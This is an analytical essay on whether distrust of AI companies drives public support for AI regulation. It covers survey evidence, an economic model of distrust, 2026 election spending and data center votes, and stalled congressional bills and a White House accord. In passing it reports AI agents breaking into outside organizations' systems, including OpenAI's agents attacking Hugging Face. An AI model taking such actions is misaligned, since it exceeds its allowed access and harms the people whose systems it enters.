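For example, a person might choose between national safety rules written by a government and international rules written by technology firms to promote innovation. Each person chose one proposal from each of nine pairs, three about AI in the workplace, three about policing and three about warfare. Because the features vary at random, a proposal that aims at safety is no more likely than any other to come from a government, so researchers can measure the effect of each feature separately.

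People chose proposals aimed at safety about 12 percentage points more often than proposals aimed at innovation. This gap slightly understates the preference, because both proposals had the same purpose in about 43 percent of pairs. The result implies that people chose safety about 61 percent of the time when the purposes differed. People preferred government control to company control by only about 3 points, which implies that they chose government control between 52 and 53 percent of the time when the two were paired.

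The figures vary a good deal between countries. In the last column, a minus sign means that people preferred rules from technology firms.

| | Average agreement that AI requires regulation (1 to 7) | Preference for safety over innovation (points) | Preference for government over firms (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **United Kingdom** | 5.54 | 22.2 | 5.2 |
| **Germany** | 5.30 | 21.0 | 5.7 |
| **United States** | 5.40 | 16.8 | 2.8 |
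| **South Africa** | 5.07 | 14.2 | −3.0 |
| **Brazil** | 5.28 | 9.3 | −2.6 |
| **India** | 4.77 | 3.0 | 1.6 |
| **China** | 5.59 | 1.3 | 10.5 |

The Indian and Chinese preferences for safety and the Indian and South African figures in the last column are too small to distinguish reliably from zero.

The preference for safety seems solid. It appears in all three subject areas and is slightly stronger among the 61 percent of respondents who passed an attention check. The preference for government control is less firm, because it depends on the order of the questions. The published figures imply that it was less than 1 point in the first set of questions, and it was stronger in the second and third. People may have warmed to government as they thought about it.

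### Trust in the companies and support for regulation

Lundgren and Tallberg then looked at which people supported regulation most strongly, controlling for factors such as age, income, education and country. People who saw AI mainly as a risk scored 0.63 points higher on the seven-point scale than those who saw it mainly as an opportunity. People who knew more about AI were also more supportive. Political ideology and trust in government made no significant difference.

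Trust in technology firms made no significant difference either. If distrust created the demand for regulation, people who trusted the firms should have been less supportive than people who didn't. The study's appendix shows that they were slightly more supportive, by 0.13 points, but the standard error is 0.08, so the gap could easily be chance. The appendix marks the figure with a star that should mean it is significant, but the key to the stars doesn't match the standard errors. A second analysis compared people who agreed that AI requires regulation with everybody else, and found that high trust raised the odds of agreeing by about 30 percent, a statistically significant result.

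In both analyses, the estimates link greater trust in companies to more support for regulation, the opposite of what we would expect if distrust drove demand for it. This does not establish that trusting companies makes people want to regulate them. Some survey respondents choose high numbers whatever the question, which would make trust and support for regulation appear to go together. People who have confidence in institutions generally may also both trust companies and expect regulation to work.

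Trust in technology firms has almost no correlation with support for regulation even when perceived risk is not held constant (0.04, on a scale from −1 to 1). This matters because people who distrust a company might conclude that its products are dangerous and want regulation for that reason, and holding perceived risk constant would hide that effect. People who trust technology firms do see AI as less risky, with a correlation of −0.37, but perceived risk has a correlation of only 0.11 with support for regulation. If distrust worked only through perceived risk, multiplying these two figures suggests that the correlation between trust and support would be about −0.04, which is also close to zero.

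Trust did matter for who people thought should write the rules. People with little trust in technology companies preferred government control more strongly than people with a lot of trust, although even the trusting group leaned slightly towards government. So distrust may do more to turn people against self-regulation than to persuade them that AI needs rules. That could matter in the United States, where President Trump announced an agreement on September 29, 2026 under which AI companies would regulate themselves, including through outside safety assessments. Quinnipiac's respondents had just said they wanted mandatory standards for companies.

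The survey took place before the break-ins and resignations of 2026, so the link between trust and support for regulation could have changed since. The trust question was also about "technology companies" in general, and some respondents might have been thinking of phone makers rather than AI companies.

Other attitudes may matter more than trust. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli, 2025) analyzed telephone interviews with 1,506 people in Germany in June 2023, using a Bayesian network, a statistical map of which answers help predict which others. Support for legal requirements on AI depended strongly on whether people considered the EU's planned rules adequate and on how they intended to vote. The finding on voting conflicts with Lundgren and Tallberg's result on ideology, though they measured views about income equality and public ownership, and did so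 in seven countries.

### Distrustful countries

The best evidence on the other side comes from economics. *Regulation and Distrust* (Aghion, Algan and colleagues, 2010) compared up to 57 countries and found that governments regulated business more heavily where people trusted one another less. Differences in distrust accounted for about a third of the variation in the number of steps legally required to open a company. Nordic and English-speaking countries had high trust and few steps, while Mediterranean, Latin American and African countries tended to have low trust and many steps.

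The pattern also holds for distrust of companies. Aghion and colleagues' estimates, which account for income, education and population, imply about 16 percent more steps in a country where the share of people with no confidence at all in major companies is 10 percentage points higher. The relationship disappears among poor countries, partly because several former communist countries had a lot of distrust and little regulation.

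They explain this with a simple mathematical model. Families raise their children to be either considerate or selfish. As adults, the children can do routine work, which produces nothing extra and harms nobody, or start a business, which produces between 0 and 1, averaging ½. A selfish entrepreneur also harms society by an amount *e*, for example by polluting or selling dangerous goods. Voters then decide whether new businesses need an official's approval.

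Officials can't tell which entrepreneurs are selfish. A considerate official therefore turns everybody away, while a selfish one lets in anybody who pays a bribe of ½. Considerate entrepreneurs refuse to pay, and only the more productive half of the selfish ones can afford to. If α is the share of people who are considerate, society's average gain is:

- ½ − (1 − α)*e* without regulation, because everybody starts a business and the selfish ones do harm;
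- ½(1 − α)²(¾ − *e*) with regulation, because a business opens only when a selfish entrepreneur meets a selfish official.

These are the results when each selfish entrepreneur does harm of 1.5:

| Share of people who are considerate | Without regulation | With regulation |
|---|---|---|
| **100%** | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| **90%** | 0.35 | 0.00 |
| **50%** | −0.25 | −0.09 |
| **0%** | −1.00 | −0.38 |

Voters prefer regulation when fewer than about 63 percent of people are considerate. In the last row, every official takes bribes, but regulation is still worth having because it keeps out the selfish entrepreneurs who can't afford to pay them. Aghion and colleagues most wanted to explain why people with corrupt governments often want more government. The answer here is that these people think badly of officials but even worse of business.

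In the model, regulation also causes distrust. Where officials can demand bribes, selfish people do better, so more families raise selfish children. A country can therefore settle into one of two stable states, with either considerate people and no regulation or selfish people and heavy regulation.

Aghion and colleagues tested whether distrust leads to regulation, using data on individuals as well as countries. People who distrusted private companies were more likely than others in the same country to think that competition was harmful. In former communist countries, people who distrusted others were 4 percentage points more likely to prefer a planned economy, twice the effect of being unemployed. These are correlations, and the published paper describes them as "consistent with, if not proving" the idea that distrust is the cause.

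### Why distrust might matter less for AI

The two studies may disagree partly because a pattern among countries may not appear among the people within one of them. A country's laws reflect its history, courts and neighbors as well as its citizens' opinions. But this can't fully explain the disagreement, because Aghion and colleagues found a similar pattern among individuals.

The questions also differed. Whether the government should control prices or plan the economy is a dispute about capitalism, and people who distrust business might well side with the government. Whether AI requires regulation is a much milder question, and a large majority agrees that it does. Distrust can't explain much about who wants regulation when nearly everyone wants it, whether or not they trust companies. Distrust might still explain who wants a halt rather than a safety plan, but Lundgren and Tallberg's question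 was too general to show this.

AI may not fit the model. In the model, only selfish entrepreneurs do harm, so somebody who trusts every entrepreneur has no reason to want regulation. But a considerate AI company could lose control of an AI system or sell a useful product that puts people out of work. If considerate entrepreneurs also did harm of 0.6 each in the model, society's average gain when everybody is considerate would be 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1 without regulation and 0 with it. Even people who trusted everybody completely would then vote for regulation.

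The public seems to worry about more than the companies' intentions. When Quinnipiac asked which concerned people more, 52 percent chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33 percent chose autonomous AI agents doing the harm. Either could happen even if AI companies mean well, because a criminal might misuse a company's AI or an agent might cause harm by accident.

The model fits AI better on another point, since people want regulation from a government they don't trust. In the AP-NORC poll, 39 percent said they trusted neither party to handle AI well, while 23 percent trusted the Democrats to do a better job and 21 percent trusted the Republicans. About eight in ten still wanted the government to prioritize keeping AI under human control.

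### The missing experiment

An experiment that changed people's opinion of a company and then measured their support for regulation would reveal more about whether distrust causes that support than further correlations would. Researchers could randomly assign people to read about Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms, the safeguard it hid from customers, or something unrelated. If the second group trusted Anthropic less than the others did but didn't support regulation more, distrust probably wouldn't be the cause. No published experiment seems to have done this with AI companies.

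An experiment testing whether bad news about an AI company increases support for regulation would need a large sample. Because 86 percent of people already support independent standards, bad news can't raise that figure much. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 86 to 89 percent, the experiment would need about 1,900 people in each group. It might be more informative to ask about stricter measures, such as stopping the development of powerful systems, because most people don't yet favor them.

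Such an experiment would also have to separate the effect of a company's conduct from the effect of AI seeming dangerous. A story about a company whose agents broke into somebody else's computers makes the company look bad and AI look dangerous, so if readers then wanted stricter rules, either belief could be the reason. A story about the hidden safeguard is a better test because it reflects on Anthropic's honesty without making its model seem more dangerous.

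### Where the distrust comes from

In August 2026 Amodei argued that the distrust long predates AI. As the head of an AI company, he has an interest in saying that the industry inherited the problem, but there is some evidence for his claim. Lundgren and Tallberg found a correlation of 0.44 between trust in technology companies and trust in government, the strongest of any pair of attitudes they reported. Some people apparently distrust powerful institutions in general. But with that correlation, one kind of trust accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in the other, so the companies' own conduct may still explain much of the distrust.

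A second explanation is that the companies have earned the distrust by breaking promises and losing control of models. If so, trust should have fallen as the incidents accumulated. Gallup's figure fell by 4 points in a year but remains higher than in 2023, when the companies had done much less to cause distrust. Quinnipiac found that 53 percent of people expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed since March 2026, even though OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in between. Opposition to a new local data center rose from 65 to 72 percent over the same months, but Claims Journal links the backlash against data centers to higher electricity prices, which people notice even if they don't follow technology news.

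People may also distrust the companies because they fear their products. In the poll of young people that TechSpot describes, 45 percent expected AI to hurt their careers and 10 percent expected it to help. Someone who expects to lose her job to a chatbot has little reason to rely on the goodwill of the company selling it, even if its safety reports are honest. The companies' leaders may have added to the fear by warning that AI could kill everyone. The correlation between trust and perceived risk fits this explanation, but it would also appear if distrust of the companies led people to see their products as dangerous.

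People can find a chatbot useful every day without trusting the person who runs the company that makes it. In Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026), the most common positive associations with AI companies were practical, led by access to information and scientific research.

If distrust comes mainly from conduct, a company that behaves better should eventually get some credit for it. Anthropic's place in the Axios Harris poll may be an example, since it also got the highest grade in the *AI Safety Index*. But most people have probably never looked at a safety grade, and Anthropic was the only AI company whose reputation hadn't moved to the right. Its quarrel with the Trump administration may have won it admirers who know very little about how it tests its models.

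## How distrust reaches elections and legislatures

Most Americans distrust the leaders of AI companies and want independent safety standards, but by early December 2026 Congress had passed no law imposing any. A popular idea can fail at any of several stages before it becomes law.

| Stage | What has to happen | What can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| **Opinion** | People want a rule | They distrust the government that would enforce it |
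| **Salience** | They want it enough to change their vote | They care more about prices, wars or the president |
| **Electoral threat** | Politicians fear losing their seats over it | The seat is safe, the rival candidates agree, or the rule's opponents spend more |
| **Legislative agenda** | Leaders schedule a vote | A committee chair or party leader prefers a different bill, or none |
| **Statute** | Both chambers pass a bill and the president signs it | Forty-one senators block it, or the president vetoes it |

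Salience is how much weight voters give an issue when they vote. A politician can lose votes by supporting a popular rule if the issue is more salient to the rule's opponents than to its supporters. In a hypothetical district of 100,000 voters, 80,000 favor mandatory testing of AI models and 20,000 oppose it. If 1 percent of supporters and 10 percent of opponents would switch candidates over the issue, a candidate who backs testing gains 800 votes and loses 2,000. A poll showing 80 percent support wouldn't reveal what share of each side would switch.

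Distrust of AI companies could affect how much voters care about regulation more than whether they support it. Lundgren and Tallberg found that trust in technology firms hardly predicts support for regulation, but they didn't ask what would change people's votes. Someone who has always favored AI rules might start voting on the issue only after hearing that a company lied about a test.

### What the super PACs spent

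Companies and investors can frighten politicians too. In the United States they do it largely through super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate that spending with candidates. Two networks of super PACs fought over AI in the 2026 midterms, each with one arm supporting Democrats and one supporting Republicans (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*).

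Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. It launched in August 2025 with around $100 million and finished the campaign with just over $20 million. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna are also among its biggest donors. The industry argues that without a national rulebook, 50 sets of state rules would slow development and help China, according to *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026).

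Public First wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei gave Public First $1 million. Anthropic has also given millions to a nonprofit associated with the network, on condition that none of the money goes to elections. That condition may matter less than it seems, since a gift for policy work can free other donors' money for campaigning.

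Leading the Future followed the method of Fairshake, a super PAC for the cryptocurrency industry. Fairshake raised a large fund and used it to punish candidates who opposed its sponsors' preferred rules and to reward allies in both parties. The threat of such spending can also deter legislators who are never targeted. A state senator who sees a colleague face $8 million of hostile advertising after writing an AI law may decide to avoid legislating on AI.

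The colleague was Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman who co-wrote the RAISE Act and ran in a Democratic primary for Congress in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. By Sledge's slightly lower count, the two networks spent $21.3 million on this contest, out of $50.7 million on all the primaries. Bores came second to Micah Lasher.

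Leading the Future could count that as a win, but Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety. Voters who cared about the issue could choose either man, so it is hard to tell from the result how many such voters there were. The result also doesn't show that the spending worked, because the side that spent nearly twice as much lost.

The table covers primary races and some general-election races. The figures for the last four races come from *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (2026), by the writer Molly White. For South Carolina, she counts nearly $4.1 million, while Stan has $4.8 million.

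| Race | What the AI groups spent | Result |
|---|---|---|
| **New York 12th District, Democratic primary** | Leading the Future: over $8.1 million against Bores. Public First: about $15 million for him | Bores lost to Lasher |
| **South Carolina, Senate** | Groups linked to Leading the Future: $4.8 million for Darline Graham (Republican) | Graham lost to Annie Andrews |
| **North Carolina 1st District** | Leading the Future: $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (Republican) in her primary. Guardrails Alliance, which favors regulation: $612,000 against her later | Buckhout lost to Don Davis |
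| **Colorado 8th District** | Public First: $600,000 against Gabe Evans (Republican) | Evans lost to Manny Rutinel |
| **Alabama 2nd District** | Public First: $960,000 for Rhett Marques (Republican) in his primary | Marques lost to Shomari Figures |
| **Nebraska, Senate** | Public First: $263,000 for Pete Ricketts (Republican) in his primary | Ricketts won |

AI super PACs of all kinds spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats. After the New York primary they mostly avoided close contests, and shortly before election day Sledge found that only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Leading the Future put about $10 million into the general election, largely in safe seats. The groups may have been retreating from an angry public, as campaign-finance observers told Sledge. Backing likely winners is also an old way to look successful. White points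 out that crypto groups give small sums to near-certain winners, which earns goodwill and improves the groups' record.

The results look more like an ordinary swing against Republicans than a judgment on AI regulation, although Public First called them "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". The Republicans Public First backed did badly too, and Stan notes that most Republicans in the closest races lost regardless of which AI network had backed them. If voters had been judging the networks' views on regulation, Public First's candidates should have done better than Leading the Future's.

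The larger spending figures that people cite mostly reflect cryptocurrency money. By White's count, the side backed by crypto and AI money lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by the morning after the election and wasted $74.7 million. More than $64 million of that was crypto money spent in Ohio against Sherrod Brown, a Democrat who won a Senate seat there.

### Data centers on the ballot

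Brown made AI data centers a central part of his campaign and called his opponent, Jon Husted, "the face of data centers". In South Carolina, Andrews called her opponent "Data Center Darline".

Voters in ten states also decided 41 local measures on data centers that day, and they backed restrictions or bans in all but one, according to *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026). Ohio had 21 of the measures. Four towns there banned data centers that use more than 25 megawatts, roughly the average consumption of 20,000 American homes. Granville, Piqua and three others banned all data centers.

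These votes are better evidence of what people think than the Senate races are, because voters were deciding only about data centers. They are still a biased sample, since campaigners are most likely to force a vote in towns where they expect to win. But in an October poll by Bowling Green State University, 71 percent of Ohioans favored a temporary ban on new data centers, so the opposition isn't confined to a few towns.

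The votes on data centers may reflect concerns about the sites rather than about AI. Residents told reporters they were worried about electricity and water use, land use, and noise from cooling systems and generators. Betz (2026), in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, also mentions energy bills, land use and local control. A person could have all of these worries about an aluminum smelter. None of them depends on whether a model might deceive its developer, and a town could ban a data center without being concerned about what OpenAI trains elsewhere.

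The same was true of the winning Democrats' platforms in Texas, as described in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026). James Talarico, who won the Senate race, wanted to end a sales-tax exemption for data centers that may cost the state $3.3 billion. Gina Hinojosa, who won the governorship, had called for a moratorium until the legislature could pass restrictions. Matthew Rodriguez, a community organizer in El Paso, told Ruddock that rural voters saw the same people closing their schools and "giving billions to data centers". The distrust he describes is mainly of the politicians who hand out the money.

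Some voters presumably connect the two issues, since someone who thinks AI will take her job has an extra reason to dislike a data center. Rick Claypool of the watchdog group Public Citizen told Sledge that the companies had underestimated public anger about both. Nobody can tell from the vote totals how many voters were thinking about AI models.

### Did distrust decide any races?

In *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, Chow (2026) credits anger over data centers with helping Democrats win control of Congress. It could have helped, but the president's party loses seats in almost every midterm election, and a swing large enough to elect a Democratic senator in Kansas would have defeated many Republicans even if no data centers had been built.

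To find out whether AI made a difference, researchers would have to compare candidates with similar ones who didn't face the issue. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Graham ran 9 points behind her party's previous result, while Republicans in comparable states where nobody mentioned AI ran 8 points behind theirs. Only one point could then be attributed to AI, and it might equally reflect how good a candidate she was. If the other Republicans had run only 3 points behind, the case for an AI effect would be much stronger.

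Even that comparison wouldn't isolate distrust of the companies, because attacks on "Data Center Darline" could persuade a voter who likes OpenAI but is angry about his electricity bill. Isolating it would take a survey that followed the same voters through the campaign, asked them separately about the companies, the technology and the data centers, and recorded who changed sides. Without such a survey, the election results can't show that distrust decided any race.

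But politicians don't wait for that kind of evidence. Every member of Congress can see that Brown attacked data centers and won, and that Graham lost despite $4.8 million in support. If members conclude that siding with AI companies is risky, the electoral threat exists whether or not they are right. Sam Altman had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

### Congress in the autumn of 2026

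AI reached the congressional agenda in September, before the election, after Jacob Coxon quit Anthropic and other current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI spoke publicly about existential risk. On September 10, the day after Coxon resigned, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators from both parties might introduce a bill as early as the following week.

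Three senators were negotiating the draft: Republican majority leader John Thune, Republican Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz, and Democrat Amy Klobuchar. It would have let the government block some models and overridden state AI laws. Stan reports that it would also have created a duty of care, requiring companies to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophes. The main dispute was over who would run the safety tests, and Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts.

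Other members had bills of their own.

- Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, wanted a federal program to assess and monitor AI systems. They asked congressional leaders for a vote, arguing that "Industry-led evaluations are not enough."
- In the House, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan were promoting the FRONTIER Act, a comprehensive bill on AI regulation.
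- Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, wanted to require a "kill switch" that a human could activate.
- Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, had a kill-switch bill too, with the switch under the companies' control.
- Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent, wanted to ban superintelligence.

Solender (2026) describes the first three in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, and argues that in recent years the parties have usually cooperated in response to crises. He cites the large infrastructure and semiconductor bills and the first major gun-safety law in decades, which Congress passed after the COVID pandemic and the attack on the Capitol. September's crisis was weak by that standard. Rogue agents had broken into other organizations' systems, but nobody had died, and the employees were mostly warning about things that hadn't happened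 yet.

The bills quickly ran into trouble getting onto the agenda. House Speaker Mike Johnson signaled that the House would do nothing on AI before a six-week recess that lasted until after the election. On September 14 President Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world and destroying humanity a "HOAX". Most bills need 60 votes to pass the Senate, and Republican senators had little reason to defy the president over a bill he might veto. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that Congress had no consensus and that the president still opposed regulation.

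Senator Kennedy planned to ask for unanimous consent, which lets the Senate pass a bill without a recorded vote unless somebody objects. He told Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, that anything more ambitious "would be impossible" before the midterms and probably afterwards too. Stanciuc (2026) wrote in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* that Congress had three AI bills and no timetable for a vote on any of them.

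By September 29 the Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar talks had stalled. Cruz said there was no bipartisan agreement on the bill, so his committee couldn't take it up until the "lame duck" session, the weeks between the election and the new Congress. "I'm frustrated by that," he said in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). Around the same time, Cruz blocked a different bill, which would have required companies to give outside access to their models for 45 days before release.

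Voters had little hold over Cruz and Trump, the two people who mattered most at this stage. Cruz won re-election in 2024 and doesn't face voters again until 2030, and the Constitution bars Trump from another term. An angry public could threaten to vote out other Republicans, who might then put pressure on Cruz and Trump, but that is slower and less certain than direct electoral pressure.

### The "morally binding" accord

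On the day the talks' failure became public, Trump gathered the heads of AI companies at the White House to sign the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed it, and Trump called it "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution, according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. The accord calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", which include outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that the vice president praised the idea of working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

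The accord and the bill that Cruz blocked both involve outsiders examining models, but the accord depends much more on the companies' character. Suppose a company's testers discover, three weeks before a launch, that its new model can break into hospital networks. Under the accord, the company decides whether to tell the outside evaluators and whether to delay the launch. If it does neither, it has broken a promise, but the promise is only morally binding, so it restrains only people who mind breaking it. Under the bill, outsiders would already have had access to the model for more than three weeks, and could have found the problem even if the company wanted to hide it.

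A company's character would still have mattered a little under the bill. A dishonest company could have handed over a tamer version of its model, and access alone doesn't stop a release. But the bill would also have dealt with race pressure, which the accord leaves in place, by imposing the same 45 days on every company.

The accord has some merits. It took effect immediately, while the Senate had spent weeks failing to agree on a text, and it includes xAI, which was absent from the employees' statement in July. Public promises also have some force, since a company that breaks one in front of its rivals and the president will be embarrassed. But Anthropic's public pledge to pause unilaterally lasted less than two and a half years.

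During the signing day's events, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The accord relies on the good judgment of people in those same jobs, because it lets them decide how to respond to future warnings.

Hiring an outside evaluator also doesn't solve the problem if the evaluator is poor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls this part of the deal a "giant loophole" and asks who audits the auditors. Her company sells accredited AI audits, so she would benefit from stricter requirements, but the question is fair, and Charlie Bullock raised nearly the same one about the evaluators in Anthropic's draft bill.

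The signatories disagree about whether the accord is enough. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", and it does refer vaguely to future "laws or regulations". David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, and treated the job as done. If voters agree with Sacks, the accord could relieve the pressure that might have produced a law, because a senator who blocks a bill can now say that the companies have already agreed to audits. No poll seems to have measured whether the accord had that effect.

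### After the election

Democrats will control Congress from January 2027, and Senator Maria Cantwell could return as chair of the Commerce Committee. In October she published a six-point framework for AI regulation. Under it, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, would set safety standards for frontier models, the government and outside groups would test the models continuously, and independent auditors would check that developers complied. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) contrasts this with the voluntary approach of the White House and some Republicans. The framework isn't yet a bill, and her staff say the penalties are still open to negotiation, though they could include criminal ones.

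A change of chair removes only one of several obstacles. A Cantwell bill would still need 60 votes in the Senate, and then either Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override his veto, which means 67 senators and 290 representatives if everybody votes. That would require many Republican votes. Quinnipiac's figures suggest that many Republican voters would approve, but Republican members of Congress would also have to fear their voters' anger about AI more than they fear Trump's anger at them.

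Trump might sign a weaker bill, particularly one that overrides state laws, which Leading the Future also wants. Democrats would then have to decide whether a mild federal law was worth losing the laws of California, New York and Illinois.

Congress can do other things without the president. *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Senator Ed Markey, a Democrat, said technology executives will need to "plant new forests for all of the subpoenas". A subpoena can force a company to hand over the internal messages that outsiders would need to judge its motives. Lieu has also suggested a bipartisan committee on AI. Hearings could make the issue more salient by keeping it in the news, although a committee that summons executives mainly to berate them won't learn much.

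In early December, bills on subjects from copyright to kill switches were still in committee, according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026). Sanders had declared a national emergency over AI and was calling for a pause in advanced development. He said AI had become a major campaign issue all over the country and that his colleagues were "beginning to wake up". They may have been, but Sanders has wanted strict rules for some time, and his hopes may have influenced his judgment.

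### Distrusting the government as well

Many Americans distrust both AI companies and the officials who would regulate them. Their distrust of officials doesn't seem to stop them from wanting rules in general, but it probably matters more when a bill gives a particular official a power such as stopping the release of a model that millions of people are waiting for.

Some opponents of regulation also appeal to distrust. In the Kansas Senate race, a conservative group called Alliance for a Better Future ran an advertisement that promoted AI and warned that politicians like Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez would regulate it "for their benefit". The advertisement accused people who want to restrain AI companies of the same self-interest that critics usually see in the companies. The group's candidate, Roger Marshall, lost, but it spent only $81,000 supporting him, too little for his defeat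 to show whether the message works.

Democrats can share this worry. One who thinks the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic out of spite has good reason to hesitate before giving the same administration legal power to block models. So a conservative and a Democrat who both distrust the companies and want them restrained can still vote against the same bill, because each imagines a president they dislike using that power.

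Kennedy's bill keeps the kill switch with the companies. This avoids giving the government a dangerous power, but it leaves the decision to the people whose judgment the switch is supposed to guard against. If a model were misbehaving and its maker stood to lose billions by turning it off, the company would have a conflict of interest. A bill can reduce both problems by giving some of the power to a third party. Cruz, for instance, has said he would like a role for "independent judges" in AI safety. Outside testers with a legal right of access would answer to neither the chief executive nor the president, though someone would still have to appoint them.

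### Anger at what people can see

Data centers are easy to hate because they are enormous, noisy and visible from the road. The risks that most worry AI researchers come from training a model or from the company's own use of it before release, and neighbors can't observe either. Making a data center quieter and giving it its own power station would not reduce those risks.

A ban in Piqua might slow AI development slightly by making computing power scarcer, but the company will more likely build elsewhere. Trump complained in September that Google wanted to put a massive plant in Finland because American permits were too hard to get. He had a political motive for saying so, but companies do move projects when permits are hard to get. Training a model in Finland instead of Ohio doesn't make it safer. If several hundred towns and a few state governments adopted bans, they could substantially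 reduce the total supply of computing power, but the shortage would affect careful and careless companies alike and wouldn't make any of them test their models.

The voters' choice made sense, though. For a family in Ohio, a higher electricity bill is a certain cost, while experts disagree about whether AI could cause a catastrophe. The voters also used the power they had, since a town council controls land use but not model testing. The problem comes later, if politicians learn that they can satisfy the public's anger about AI by canceling a tax exemption, without passing an independent testing law that few people would notice.

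People can also direct their anger at a company because it is visible. Anthropic talks about catastrophe more than its rivals do, so people who fear a catastrophe think of Anthropic. The MisAnthropic Statement singled it out, although the *AI Safety Index* ranks it first, and xAI has faced no comparable statement. There are decent reasons to hold a leading company to a higher standard, and Anthropic's models are among the most capable. But if the most visible companies draw the most criticism, a company can avoid much of it by keeping quiet about the dangers of its products.

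### Should campaigners attack the companies?

People who want to slow AI down have argued for years about whether to treat the companies as enemies. In August 2022, Scott Alexander set out the dispute on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, by imagining that oil companies and environmental activists saw themselves as one "fossil fuel community". Exxon would do "fossil fuel capabilities", Greenpeace would do "fossil fuel safety", and they would all go to the same parties. He wrote that AI worked roughly this way. People who feared that AI might end the world were friends with the people building it, and had helped to found and fund DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. He asked why AI safety advocates didn't fight AI companies the way environmentalists fight oil companies.

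A large advantage of hostility is that it makes a broader coalition possible. Alexander suggested bringing together advocates of algorithmic fairness, conservatives who dislike technology companies, trade unions, and civil libertarians worried about surveillance. These groups want different things, but many of them could agree that the companies need restraining, and few would join a campaign that praised Anthropic. He also cited regulations that had more or less stopped an industry, including European restrictions on genetically modified crops and American restrictions on nuclear power.

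The nuclear example can count against him. Many people who worry about climate change now think that restricting nuclear power kept coal plants running longer. If they are right, the campaigners succeeded in restricting the wrong energy source, and the result was worse.

Alexander nevertheless concluded in 2022 that the case for turning on the companies was "pretty slim". The companies employed good safety teams, paid them well and gave them access to the newest models, and might stop if safety advocates started fighting them. AI researchers outside the companies, who were then neutral or friendly towards safety work, might become as hostile to its supporters as Texas oilmen are to environmentalists. Public shaming would also do the most harm to companies whose leaders could feel shame. If OpenAI slowed down and Facebook (now Meta) didn't, he wrote, the world might get superintelligence a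 few years later from a company that cared less about safety. If all the American companies slowed down, it might come even later, from China.

Alexander thought events might become strange enough to create "a growing constituency for doing something", and the polls and ballot measures of 2026 suggest that there is one now. The broad coalition he described also exists, at least on paper, since safety researchers and accelerationists both signed the MisAnthropic Statement. But accelerationists are unlikely to support the laws that safety researchers want, so their shared opposition to a company doesn't necessarily mean they will support the same bill.

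Campaigners' allies inside the companies have also become more valuable, now that so many employees have signed the "Pacing the Frontier" statement and Evan Hubinger has publicly backed Coxon. Legislators are more likely to listen to these employees than to professional campaigners, because employees have seen the work and have something to lose. If campaigners call everyone at Anthropic reckless, some employees may stop talking to them, while others might feel ashamed and speak up sooner. The reaction probably depends on whether campaigners attack the company's decisions or the people who work there.

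There is no good evidence on which approach works better. No study seems to have compared them for AI, and cases from the past two years support different conclusions.

- California passed SB 53 with Anthropic's support, which is a point for cooperation. But the law mostly requires things that careful companies were already doing.
- The campaigns against data centers were openly hostile and won 40 votes out of 41. They had the advantage of a concrete local grievance, which a campaign about model testing would lack.
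- The warnings of September 2026 revived several bills in Congress within a week, according to Solender. They came from people who had worked inside the companies and were now criticizing them, so they count partly for each side. None of those bills has passed.

Different groups could also take different roles, with one attacking the companies and another negotiating with them. The negotiators would look reasonable by comparison, and a company might accept their terms to avoid worse ones. This happens in labor disputes and could happen here, but only if the companies see the two groups as separate. AI safety is a small field, and people on both sides have often shared an office or an apartment. An executive who has just read a furious open letter may not distinguish the critics from the next researcher who asks for access to a model.
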